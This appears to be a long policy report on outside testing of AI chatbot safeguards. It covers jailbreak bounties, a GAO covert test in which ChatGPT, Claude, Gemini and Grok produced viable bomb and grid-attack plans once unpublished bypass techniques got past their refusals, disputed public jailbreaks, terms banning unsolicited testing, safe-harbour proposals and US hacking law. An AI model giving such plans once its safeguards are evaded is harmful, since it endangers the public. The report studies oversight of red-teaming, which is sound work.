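In a bounty, the provider chooses the forbidden questions, who may attack, and how complete an answer must be to count as a success. OpenAI's bounty for biological safeguards on GPT-5.5, for example, admits researchers by invitation or application and asks them to solve a set of challenges with a single jailbreak. Even the institute's six-hour result on GPT-5.5 concerned requests OpenAI had supplied. This control limits the results to dangers the company already had in mind, though it isn't improper.

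When Anthropic published the results of the first bounty, the software developer Willison was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection was reasonable, because participants did extract some harmful information, and a person who needed only one of the answers they obtained would not have needed answers to the other nine questions. Anthropic's later reports partly meet the objection by counting attacks that answer six or seven of the eight questions, but they don't include a count of attacks that answer five or fewer.

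0DIN, a bug bounty that Anthropic doesn't run, claims 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*. 0DIN collects jailbreaks that have worked before and checks which still work on a new model. Its count of 11 and Anthropic's count of zero can both be right, because Anthropic counts only universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to widely available tools scores 0, however reliably it gets past the safeguards. Under the draft, assessors can raise a calculated score but can't lower it, which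 makes it harder for a company to play down a finding. However, someone still has to judge what existing tools can do, and the provider has an interest in the result.

Anthropic has been fairly open in what it publishes. It printed the institute's unflattering findings, listed the weaknesses of its own bounty and disclosed that outside experts had broken the two-stage version. But it understandably keeps the successful attacks and the answers they produced private, so outsiders can't score them by another standard. It also hasn't published figures on how effort varied between participants, which it could release anonymously without helping an attacker. With those figures, readers could replace the assumption of uniform effort with a more realistic one.

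Still, there is a good argument for a narrow target. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expert knowledge would need help with many steps to make a weapon and couldn't tell whether any one answer was correct. Such a person would need a jailbreak that works reliably across most questions and gives detailed answers. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Counting every harmful-looking reply would therefore exaggerate the danger from some attacks.

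Fixed questions and a written marking scheme also make the results easier to use. Anthropic found that people sent in better reports once they had sample questions and could see how it would mark the answers. It also turned about 7,000 exchanges from the bounties into a permanent test, which it used to compare designs such as the probe before paying people to attack them. An open invitation to find anything harmful would have produced more varied results, but they would have been harder to use for comparing classifiers.

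## Tests made without the company's permission

A tester who doesn't ask for permission can choose what to look for and what counts as finding it. The provider can't prepare because it doesn't know about the test. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a terrorist attack. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 October 2026 and released it publicly on 18 November.

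### The covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security or the economy. The investigators tested each of the four most used platforms once, with a randomly assigned scenario. Two platforms got a scenario about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two got one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

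*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), describes how the investigators used individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free plans and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. They had agreed to end a test once the platform produced information that looked usable, or after 24 working hours without any. Each test took less than 12 hours.

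The investigators began with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but none worked on any of the four platforms. The investigators later got past the refusals with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish.

### How experts judged the answers

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that every platform suggested a method of attack and a specific location in a major US city. Two also gave an exact date and time, and one gave a season.

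The investigators took the answers to a bomb squad commander and to a director at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. Kevin Walsh, a director at the agency, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

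The agency called the information "viable", meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. It did not claim that an attack would succeed, since that would also depend on things like the weather and the police. Nobody built a device, and the agency acknowledged that it could not check every step because of safety and time limits.

The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one had roads in the wrong places and another left out high walls that would hide the targets. Brinsa adds that one platform chose a convention centre on a date when it had no event. These mistakes are only partly reassuring, because an attacker who visited the site beforehand could notice and correct some of them, as the investigators did.

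GAO says the information wasn't new. It is concerned that the platforms combined it into workable plans within hours, which it says would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests provide little evidence for that comparison, because all four used a chatbot and nobody measured how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. On the draft severity scale for cyberattacks, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, and by that reasoning the seriousness of these results depends on the missing comparison.

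### What the companies replied

All four companies told the agency that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of a model. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. The agency shared its findings with companies that asked for them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

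Anthropic also objected to comparisons between the models. It is right that the results can't support a ranking, since each platform had only one test, in one of the two scenarios. Readers also couldn't rank the platforms because the agency labelled them A to D without identifying them.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. By that count, ChatGPT behaved as intended 99% of the time, but the investigators still obtained information they judged viable. Walsh described a similar conversation with representatives of one of the companies, which he didn't name. They said that about a third of more than 300 exchanges were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less dangerous. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," Walsh said, so in his view the safeguards hadn't worked.

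Both sides can be right, because OpenAI counted answers while the agency judged the outcome of a whole test. The contests on AI agents produced a similar gap between rates per attempt and rates per session. But OpenAI's figure doesn't show how the plan got past its safeguards, and outsiders can't find out without the transcripts. The three faulty answers may have contained everything the investigators needed, in which case OpenAI should improve its checks on individual answers. Or many acceptable answers may have added up to a dangerous plan, in which case OpenAI would need a safeguard that follows the whole conversation.

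SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the answers came from paid accounts in the United States, for which it has separate moderation policies. Brinsa, citing FedScoop, says the company treats these accounts as less risky than free or foreign ones. Test results from one kind of account may therefore not apply to another.

### How much four tests can measure

The agency acknowledged that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage. Four successes in four tests still carry some information. If the investigators' approach had the same chance *p* of working in every test, the chance of four successes would be *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.47. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with an approach that usually fails, but compatible with one that works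 half the time.

Even this assumes the four platforms and the two scenarios were equally difficult, which they probably weren't. Each platform had one attempt, which succeeded, but an approach that works only 5% of the time would also succeed on its first attempt once in 20 tries. The agency also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An investigator posing as a beginner may know much more than a real one.

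More tests would have helped, though probably less than people expect. Twenty tests on each platform, at 12 hours each, would take up to 960 working hours. If half of the tests on one platform succeeded, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Covert testing like this is therefore a poor way to measure how often safeguards fail, but a reasonable way to find out whether they can fail for someone with an ordinary account.

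### What secrecy adds and what it hides

Covert testers sign up as customers, so they test the same product that everyone else uses. Permitted testers are sometimes given something different, such as the older model in Anthropic's Fable 5 bounty or the wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute.

A covert test also covers how a company responds to suspicious accounts. Contests and bounties often leave this out, as Anthropic's public demonstration did. In the government's test, one company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended and the investigators had what they wanted.

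Computer security offers a clearer example of what an unannounced test can measure. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* describes how a team from the US government's cybersecurity agency got into another federal agency's network, partly through an outdated web server, and went unnoticed for five months. An announced test could have found the server, but it couldn't have shown how long staff would take to notice an intruder they weren't expecting.

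Secrecy limits what testers can learn, because they see only what appears on the screen. Two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and the investigators couldn't tell whether a safeguard had removed them or something had gone wrong. They also couldn't see whether a classifier had flagged the conversation or an employee had read it. A company might have noticed the account and decided to keep watching it. Government testers working with Anthropic, by contrast, have had access to the classifiers' scores.

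Without that view, the investigators could show that dangerous information got through but not which layer of protection had failed to stop it. Walsh suggested that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". This explanation is plausible and fits what Longpre and colleagues say about telling researchers apart from criminals, but the investigators did not test it by changing the information a platform had about the user and checking whether its answers changed.

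### Pliny's disputed claim about Claude Fable 5

Individuals also test models without permission, and they usually publish much sooner. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentions researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who attacks new models and posts the results online, is probably the best known of these testers. In June 2026 Pliny claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim.

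Pliny and Anthropic were judging the attack by different standards. Public jailbreakers generally consider a model broken once it gives an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic also considers how harmful the answer is and how many other requests the method unlocks, so Pliny could see a break where Anthropic sees a minor problem or none.

Outsiders had little chance to check whether the jailbreak worked, because Anthropic took the model offline on 12 June, days after Pliny published the attack. A failed attempt after the model returned would not have shown that the attack had never worked, since Anthropic could have changed the safeguards in the meantime. The bug bounty program 0DIN treats the attack as genuine and blames it for the shutdown, though accounts of the cause differ.

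Posted answers are also hard to judge. A reader can see that a model discussed a forbidden subject but may not know whether the instructions would work, or whether they go beyond what a library book contains. The government's investigators needed a bomb squad commander to tell them whether the instructions would work. Anthropic has marking schemes for its own tests, but an outsider who accepted its verdict would be relying on the company whose product was in dispute. A fair ruling would have required a neutral expert with the full transcript, a standard that both sides had accepted beforehand, and access to the model as it was on the day of the attack.

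### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, found that 130 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count fell by 30% between the first two models and by 88% between the last two.

The last figure is less certain than the others. 0DIN says it finished its run before access ended, but also that the shutdown cut its testing short and that 11 is a minimum. If it tried the whole catalogue, the comparison with 91 is fair, and the number would rise only as people found new attacks. If it tried only part, the missing tests could explain some of the apparent improvement. 0DIN doesn't say whether it tried the whole catalogue, how many jailbreaks it tried on each model, or how harmful an answer had to be to count.

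Even a complete run would mainly show how well a model resists known attacks. Companies can train against familiar jailbreaks, and 0DIN pays researchers to disclose theirs responsibly, so an old jailbreak should become less useful over time. Someone with a new jailbreak might have found Fable 5 no harder to break than Opus 4.8, and 0DIN's counts would be the same.

0DIN also sells a scanner that tests AI systems against known attacks. In its announcement, 0DIN recommends this sort of testing and predicts that the count for Fable 5 will rise, both of which help its business. But a steep fall in working jailbreaks does not obviously help it sell a scanner, and 0DIN credits Anthropic for the fall, which makes the general trend easier to believe.

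Other evidence also suggests that safeguards have improved. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. The UK institute found that some newer models took its experts hours to break instead of minutes. This is better evidence than 0DIN's counts alone, because the institute's experts were not limited to a list of old attacks.

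### Whether permission could have produced the same findings

The UK institute's permitted testers had already broken every system they tried, so another successful jailbreak in 2026 was unsurprising. The government's covert test added evidence about ordinary use by showing that people with consumer accounts and common techniques could get a plan from each of four leading products in less than two working days, and that a company might suspend the account too late. The test also checked the answers at real locations and with practitioners, which is more than most permitted tests do, although this checking did not require secrecy.

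The choice of subject probably depended on the tester's independence. Anthropic's bounties concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, while the government asked about a homemade bomb and electrical substations. Attacks of this second kind are less catastrophic, but they need no rare materials or advanced training, so more people could attempt them. A company deciding where to spend its testing budget could reasonably give them lower priority and never learn how its product handles questions about them.

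A provider could still permit most of what the investigators did. It could agree in advance to unannounced tests over the coming year, from accounts it couldn't identify and on subjects the tester chose. Afterwards, it would give the tester its internal records, which would show whether a safeguard had deleted the chats. A few senior employees would need to know about the agreement, in case the company reported a tester to the police. The agreement would also remove the threat of account bans, which discourages testers who don't work for a government.

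In airport security, the US Transportation Security Administration already covertly tests the screening at its own checkpoints, so the organisation has consented even though the staff on duty don't know. But the weaknesses such tests find may not get fixed. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* reports that the administration set up a process in 2015 for dealing with the weaknesses it found, and that the process had not yet resolved any when auditors reviewed it.

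Permission seems to help companies fix the weaknesses that testers find. Anthropic says that government testers it worked with found a universal jailbreak that its standard detection missed, and that it redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than block only that attack. After the covert test, all four companies said they had improved their products, but the published accounts don't connect any particular change to what the investigators found.

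Companies can refuse permission, which is the main difficulty with relying on it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). If a model like that is on public sale, a covert tester can still buy a subscription and test it, and the results may be the only evidence about its safeguards that the company did not help produce.

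## Company rules on probing and the proposed safe harbour

Chatbot subscribers agree to terms that usually forbid most of what a covert tester does. Since Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, companies have set up more programmes for testers they choose, but OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid uninvited jailbreaking.

### What the current terms forbid

OpenAI's ban is the broader of the two. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as weapons development and gambling. The first phrase covers more than jailbreaking. Read literally, it applies to someone who asks ChatGPT plain questions to see whether it gives bad advice about self-harm. OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about using its models to train other models. The passage doesn't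 define where evaluation ends and safety testing begins, so a careful researcher would have to ask.

OpenAI may make exceptions for particular partners after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what precautions they will take. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anyone else who gets around the safeguards may lose access or face "other penalties", though they can appeal.

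OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, apply to individual users outside Europe. These users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or use a program to collect the model's answers, which rules out most automated testing of ChatGPT. They must also register with accurate information. GAO's investigators used false identities, so they presumably did not do this. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account if the user breaks the terms or if it decides that their use could cause harm. Most disputes go to private arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

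Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas. Penalties range from a warning to permanent loss of access, and a banned user may not return through another account. Anthropic adds that being blocked is not in itself a violation, so a researcher who triggers a classifier by accident has not automatically broken the rules.

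Two of Anthropic's exceptions are easy to mistake for permission to attack Claude's safeguards. The first allows people to use Claude for security research on other systems whose owners have agreed to it, but does not cover testing Claude itself. The second is a set of verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give approved applicants adjusted safeguards so that they can do ordinary professional work that would otherwise be blocked.

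Google and Meta also prohibited jailbreaking when Longpre and colleagues reviewed their terms in 2024. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property, so a downloaded model could still carry restrictions on what people did with their findings. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences between the November 2025 terms of Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A researcher comparing the five companies' models has five contracts to follow, and the companies can change them partway through a study. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

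### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of these companies already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These promises did not cover people who got a model to produce hate speech, although the company would want to know about that flaw too. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

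Some of the researchers described two partial exceptions in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if testers properly disclosed what they found, but did not explicitly promise not to sue. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. It is unclear how much this protects academics now that OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, and they would be wise to ask OpenAI which rule takes priority.

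One of the proposal's two promises is a legal safe harbour, under which a company agrees not to sue or threaten anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The company gives up claims under US laws on hacking and copy protection, and waives any of its own terms that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. But it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company should not be the only judge of good faith.

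Under the technical safe harbour, a company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, even when their findings go against its interests. A university or similar body could approve researchers in advance. Researchers would send their requests using a code that identifies the approving body, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but run an open appeals process and reinstate any researcher it had wrongly penalised.

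In return, researchers accept duties that mostly come from computer security. They test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They avoid damaging systems or disrupting other users. If they find private data, they stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies. The company's promises would cover research into any behaviour the usage policy forbids, so it could not limit protection to tests it was comfortable with.

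### One researcher under each promise

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses when asked in Amharic. She plans to send 600 requests over ten days from her only account, which she also uses to write code for her thesis. She intends to report what she finds and publish it 90 days later. At the end of the fourth day, an automated system flags her requests and the company closes her account.

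If the company had made only the legal promise, she could be confident that it wouldn't sue. But it could still have cut off her access without breaking that promise. She would then have sent just 240 of her requests and lost a tool she needs for other work.

If the company had made only the technical promise, the student would get her account back on appeal and could finish the study. The company's lawyers might still write to say she had broken the terms she agreed to. Their case might be weak, but few students could afford to contest it in court, and her university might advise her not to publish.

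With both promises, she could finish the study, report the problem and publish. She could still face prosecution or a lawsuit from someone other than the company, and the company might dispute whether she had met her duties. A slow appeal could also spoil the study if the company replaced the model while she waited. Approval in advance would therefore help her more than a right of appeal, although a hobbyist might find no institution willing to vouch for them.

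For most researchers, the promise about accounts is probably more useful than the one about lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues know of four companies that suspended accounts during public-interest research, but their closest example of a lawsuit over research is a dispute between OpenAI and the *New York Times*. The newspaper had sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A student without the newspaper's lawyers might give up after a single legal letter.

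### HackerOne's ready-made promise

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by the proposal's authors, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. In January 2026, HackerOne, the company that runs Anthropic's bounties, published a promise that any of its customers could adopt. In Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the US Justice Department's assurances to security researchers don't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for clearer guidance before deciding that industry should act.

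A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised. It exempts the research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis", and it won't sue or report the researchers. Demanding payment before handing over findings or copying a model to build a competing product may count as bad faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards.

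This is close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it includes no explicit promise not to suspend accounts. The exemption from the terms should help, since a company has little basis for banning someone under a rule that doesn't apply to them. But companies often reserve other grounds for suspension, such as OpenAI's right to act against any use it considers risky.

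Adopting HackerOne's safe harbour statement doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing. A company could display the safe harbour badge and still open only its website to testing. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model couldn't authorise attacks on the model. The statement would therefore matter most for jailbreak research if the few companies that make leading models adopted it.

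HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the statement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch the protection on. The published record of Anthropic's security bounty, dated 7 May 2026, has a blank field for the AI safe harbour. That is weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted it, because the field for HackerOne's older security safe harbour is blank too. The policy's text is more informative, because in it Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and keeps the "sole determination" of good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

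HackerOne turns on the older promise by default for new bounty programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI one. That probably slows adoption. Once a company has opted in, though, it can't easily back out, because only HackerOne's staff can switch the protection off.

### Programmes for chosen testers

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated 14 February 2025), Anthropic promises not to sue people who report technical flaws in its websites and apps. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic nevertheless says there that it welcomes reports of jailbreaks, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. People can therefore report a jailbreak fairly safely unless they went looking for it, in which case they have to admit to breaking the usage policy. Anthropic may never punish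 anyone for such a report, but it could remove the doubt by promising not to.

In the policy, Anthropic also asks people who find technical flaws to keep them secret until it gives written notice. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing. However, the policy sets no deadline, while the 2024 proposal would usually let researchers publish after 90 days.

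Anthropic takes applications from people who want to attack its models' safeguards. Participants in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell people that the programme exists, but give up some control over what else they publish.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between open and private testing. In March 2026, it announced a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injections that hijack another person's agent at least 50% of the time, but not jailbreaks. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that could still be dangerous. If someone sent ten people an attack that works one time in ten, it would have a 65% chance of hijacking at least one agent. For jailbreaks, OpenAI runs occasional private bounties on particular dangers and asks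 researchers to apply.

OpenAI also has a standing network of outside testers. Johnson reports that the company vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme accepts applications from researchers who study safety and misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Johnson's request for comment.

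Microsoft gives outsiders more freedom to choose their questions. In July 2026 it announced an External Red Team Alliance, described in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through it, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents without asking for particular results, and is building a network of specialists to take part in its own tests. One of the labs, at New York University, received $25,000 (NYU, 2026).

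Unrestricted gifts partly address the complaint that companies choose what outsiders study, but Microsoft still chose the recipients, and a lab that hopes for another gift may hesitate to embarrass it. The announcement doesn't mention lawsuits or account suspensions. A lab that wants to attack another company's model will still need that company's permission.

| Programme | Who can take part | Are jailbreaks included? |
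|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | The public, with a few legal exclusions | No, though Anthropic accepts reports |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Researchers who sign up | No |
| OpenAI's private bounties | Approved applicants | Yes, for chosen dangers |
| OpenAI's tester network | Approved applicants, when OpenAI commissions them | If OpenAI asks for them |
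| Microsoft's alliance | Labs and specialists Microsoft selects | Labs choose their own research |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended a different kind of protection, in which governments and developers would create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", where nobody is responsible for harm. This might happen if the law shielded an auditor from blame for a careless audit and the company escaped blame by pointing to the same audit.

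Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who behaves well, while Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and would expect them to meet a professional standard. These stricter conditions make sense for auditors who see a company's internal records, since carelessness could expose the model itself. They would suit the student with the Amharic prompts less well, because she sees only what any customer sees and may have no way to become accredited. A company could reasonably use the looser rule for ordinary accounts and the stricter one for access to its internal systems.

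### Evidence that the rules deter research

The best-documented suspensions are those of an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It did not refund him, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The artist still published his findings, so this case shows that the rules could make research expensive, but not that they stopped it.

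Longpre and colleagues keep most of the other suspensions anonymous to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check why the companies acted or whether the researchers had done something else wrong. They can't learn this from company figures either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but doesn't separate researchers from spammers or people trying to build weapons.

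The need for permission narrowed Feffer and colleagues' experiment, which left out the closed models of companies that hadn't replied to their requests. But those companies didn't threaten anyone, and the researchers may just have been cautious.

Longpre and colleagues also collected accounts from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. According to these accounts, many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, then limit their own work to what that person did without repercussions. Some believe knowing someone at OpenAI helps when applying for access, and some never hear back. They also disagree about basic matters, such as whether to warn a company before publishing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Longpre said that less prominent researchers also fear losing job opportunities at these companies.

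These accounts are plausible, but they come from people campaigning for a change in the rules, so they could exaggerate how badly companies treat researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge another bias, which may work in the opposite direction. They heard from people who had chosen to do safety research and not from those who had been put off it, who may be the people most affected.

There is also evidence that the rules don't stop much probing. Researchers have published many jailbreaks of closed models, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Pseudonymous testers such as Pliny post their attacks openly. The rules seem more likely to affect who does the work and which models they choose. Someone whose job depends on one account has more to lose than a hobbyist. Llama's popularity among researchers fits this explanation, although open-weight models like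 it would attract researchers even if closed models had no restrictions.

A survey could test this if it included people who had left the field and asked about specific studies they had dropped or changed. University ethics boards could count the proposals that researchers rewrote because of a provider's terms. Companies could publish how many suspended users said they were doing research and how many of those got their accounts back. That last figure would be the easiest to produce, since the companies presumably already have the appeals.

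### The companies' reasons and the replies

Companies have good reason to worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects people based on what they do, not their job title. To qualify, someone must have reported the flaw, respected other people's privacy and kept the details confidential, all of which a company can check afterwards. HackerOne's statement similarly covers only research reported to the company.

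Reporting is a useful test, but a patient attacker could pass it by reporting a minor jailbreak and keeping a better one. The attacker would then have a credible excuse for weeks of suspicious requests. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not help malicious users any more than the present system does, because protection would depend on what they did. This is convincing for lawsuits, which take place after the facts have come out, but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to leave the account open while it waits to see what someone does.

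Users' intent is harder to judge at scale. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human reviewers among the methods OpenAI uses to monitor its services. None of these can reliably show why somebody asked a question. Thousands of automated requests, for example, could be a safety test or an attempt to copy the model, so a company that waited for proof of bad intent would stop very few people in time.

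An appeals process would have to find a small number of researchers among many other users. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the accounts Anthropic banned in those six months, or 145 accounts, belonged to genuine researchers. Suppose also that all 145 researchers appealed, along with enough other users to bring the total to 5% of everyone banned. Reviewers would receive 72,500 appeals, one in 500 of them from a researcher. If they judged 99% of cases correctly, they would restore the accounts of about 144 researchers. They would also restore the accounts of about 724 people who had falsely claimed to be researchers or simply looked like them, so about five in six of the accounts restored as research would be mistakes.

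All of these numbers except the total are invented, and many of the people restored by mistake would be harmless. But they show why a company might hesitate to promise generous appeals. They are also a reason to prefer the other version of the technical safe harbour, in which universities approve researchers beforehand. Reviewers would then see perhaps a few hundred applications, each with a name, a plan and an institution responsible for any misuse. Approved researchers' requests would carry the institution's code, so the monitoring system wouldn't have to infer their intent.

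Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company approving research partners in advance could accept very few institutions or leave out its critics. They suggest that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners. This would reduce favouritism among established institutions, but it would do little for independent testers, some of whom are very good at finding jailbreaks.

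Companies can also argue that testers they choose learn more. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* name the UK and US government institutes and the nonprofit METR among the organisations that have tested its models. A company can show such testers information that would help an attacker, as Anthropic did with its classifiers' scores, but it could hardly show the same to everyone with an account. A few trusted testers with good access will often be better at explaining a weakness and checking the fix than a crowd that sees only the final answers.

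Longpre and colleagues don't dispute the value of these programmes, and their proposal would let companies keep running them. But they argue that invitations are not enough, because a company is unlikely to invite people to look for problems it would prefer not to discuss. The safe harbour would give basic protection to people who were not invited.

Companies could also make their chosen testers more independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that contracts be standardized to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Companies could apply some of these rules to their tester networks and private bounties, for example by publishing the standard contract and letting testers report how much they were paid.

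## What the law allows outside testers to do

Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a breach of contract, not a crime. The company can close the account or sue, but a prosecutor would need to show that the tester broke a law. The two U.S. laws that matter most to testers are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed both long before the public could use hosted models, which run on their providers' computers, and neither law fits jailbreaking well.

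### Hacking law and the meaning of authorisation

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. People exceed authorised access when they have permission to use a computer but use it to get information they aren't entitled to. Everyone who uses a hosted model accesses the provider's computers, so a tester's legal position depends on what counts as authorisation.

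The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer took money to look up a number plate in a police database, which he had permission to use only for his work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up number plates and his reason for doing so didn't matter. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. On this view, someone with a chatbot account doesn't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

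The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to bar access or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password. Lower courts had already given testers some help. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a site's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court took a similar view of terms of use, but held that a company had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A tester who continues after a ban therefore takes a much greater risk than one the company has never contacted.

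A provider could argue that a safeguard is a barrier to access and that a jailbreak obtains information from behind it. This argument seems weak for most harmful answers, because the model composes them on request rather than opening a stored file that the user was barred from seeing. It is stronger if an attack retrieves another customer's conversation. Prompt injection can create a clearer problem, because someone who plants text to hijack a stranger's agent may get into that stranger's email account, and permission from the model's provider wouldn't cover that.

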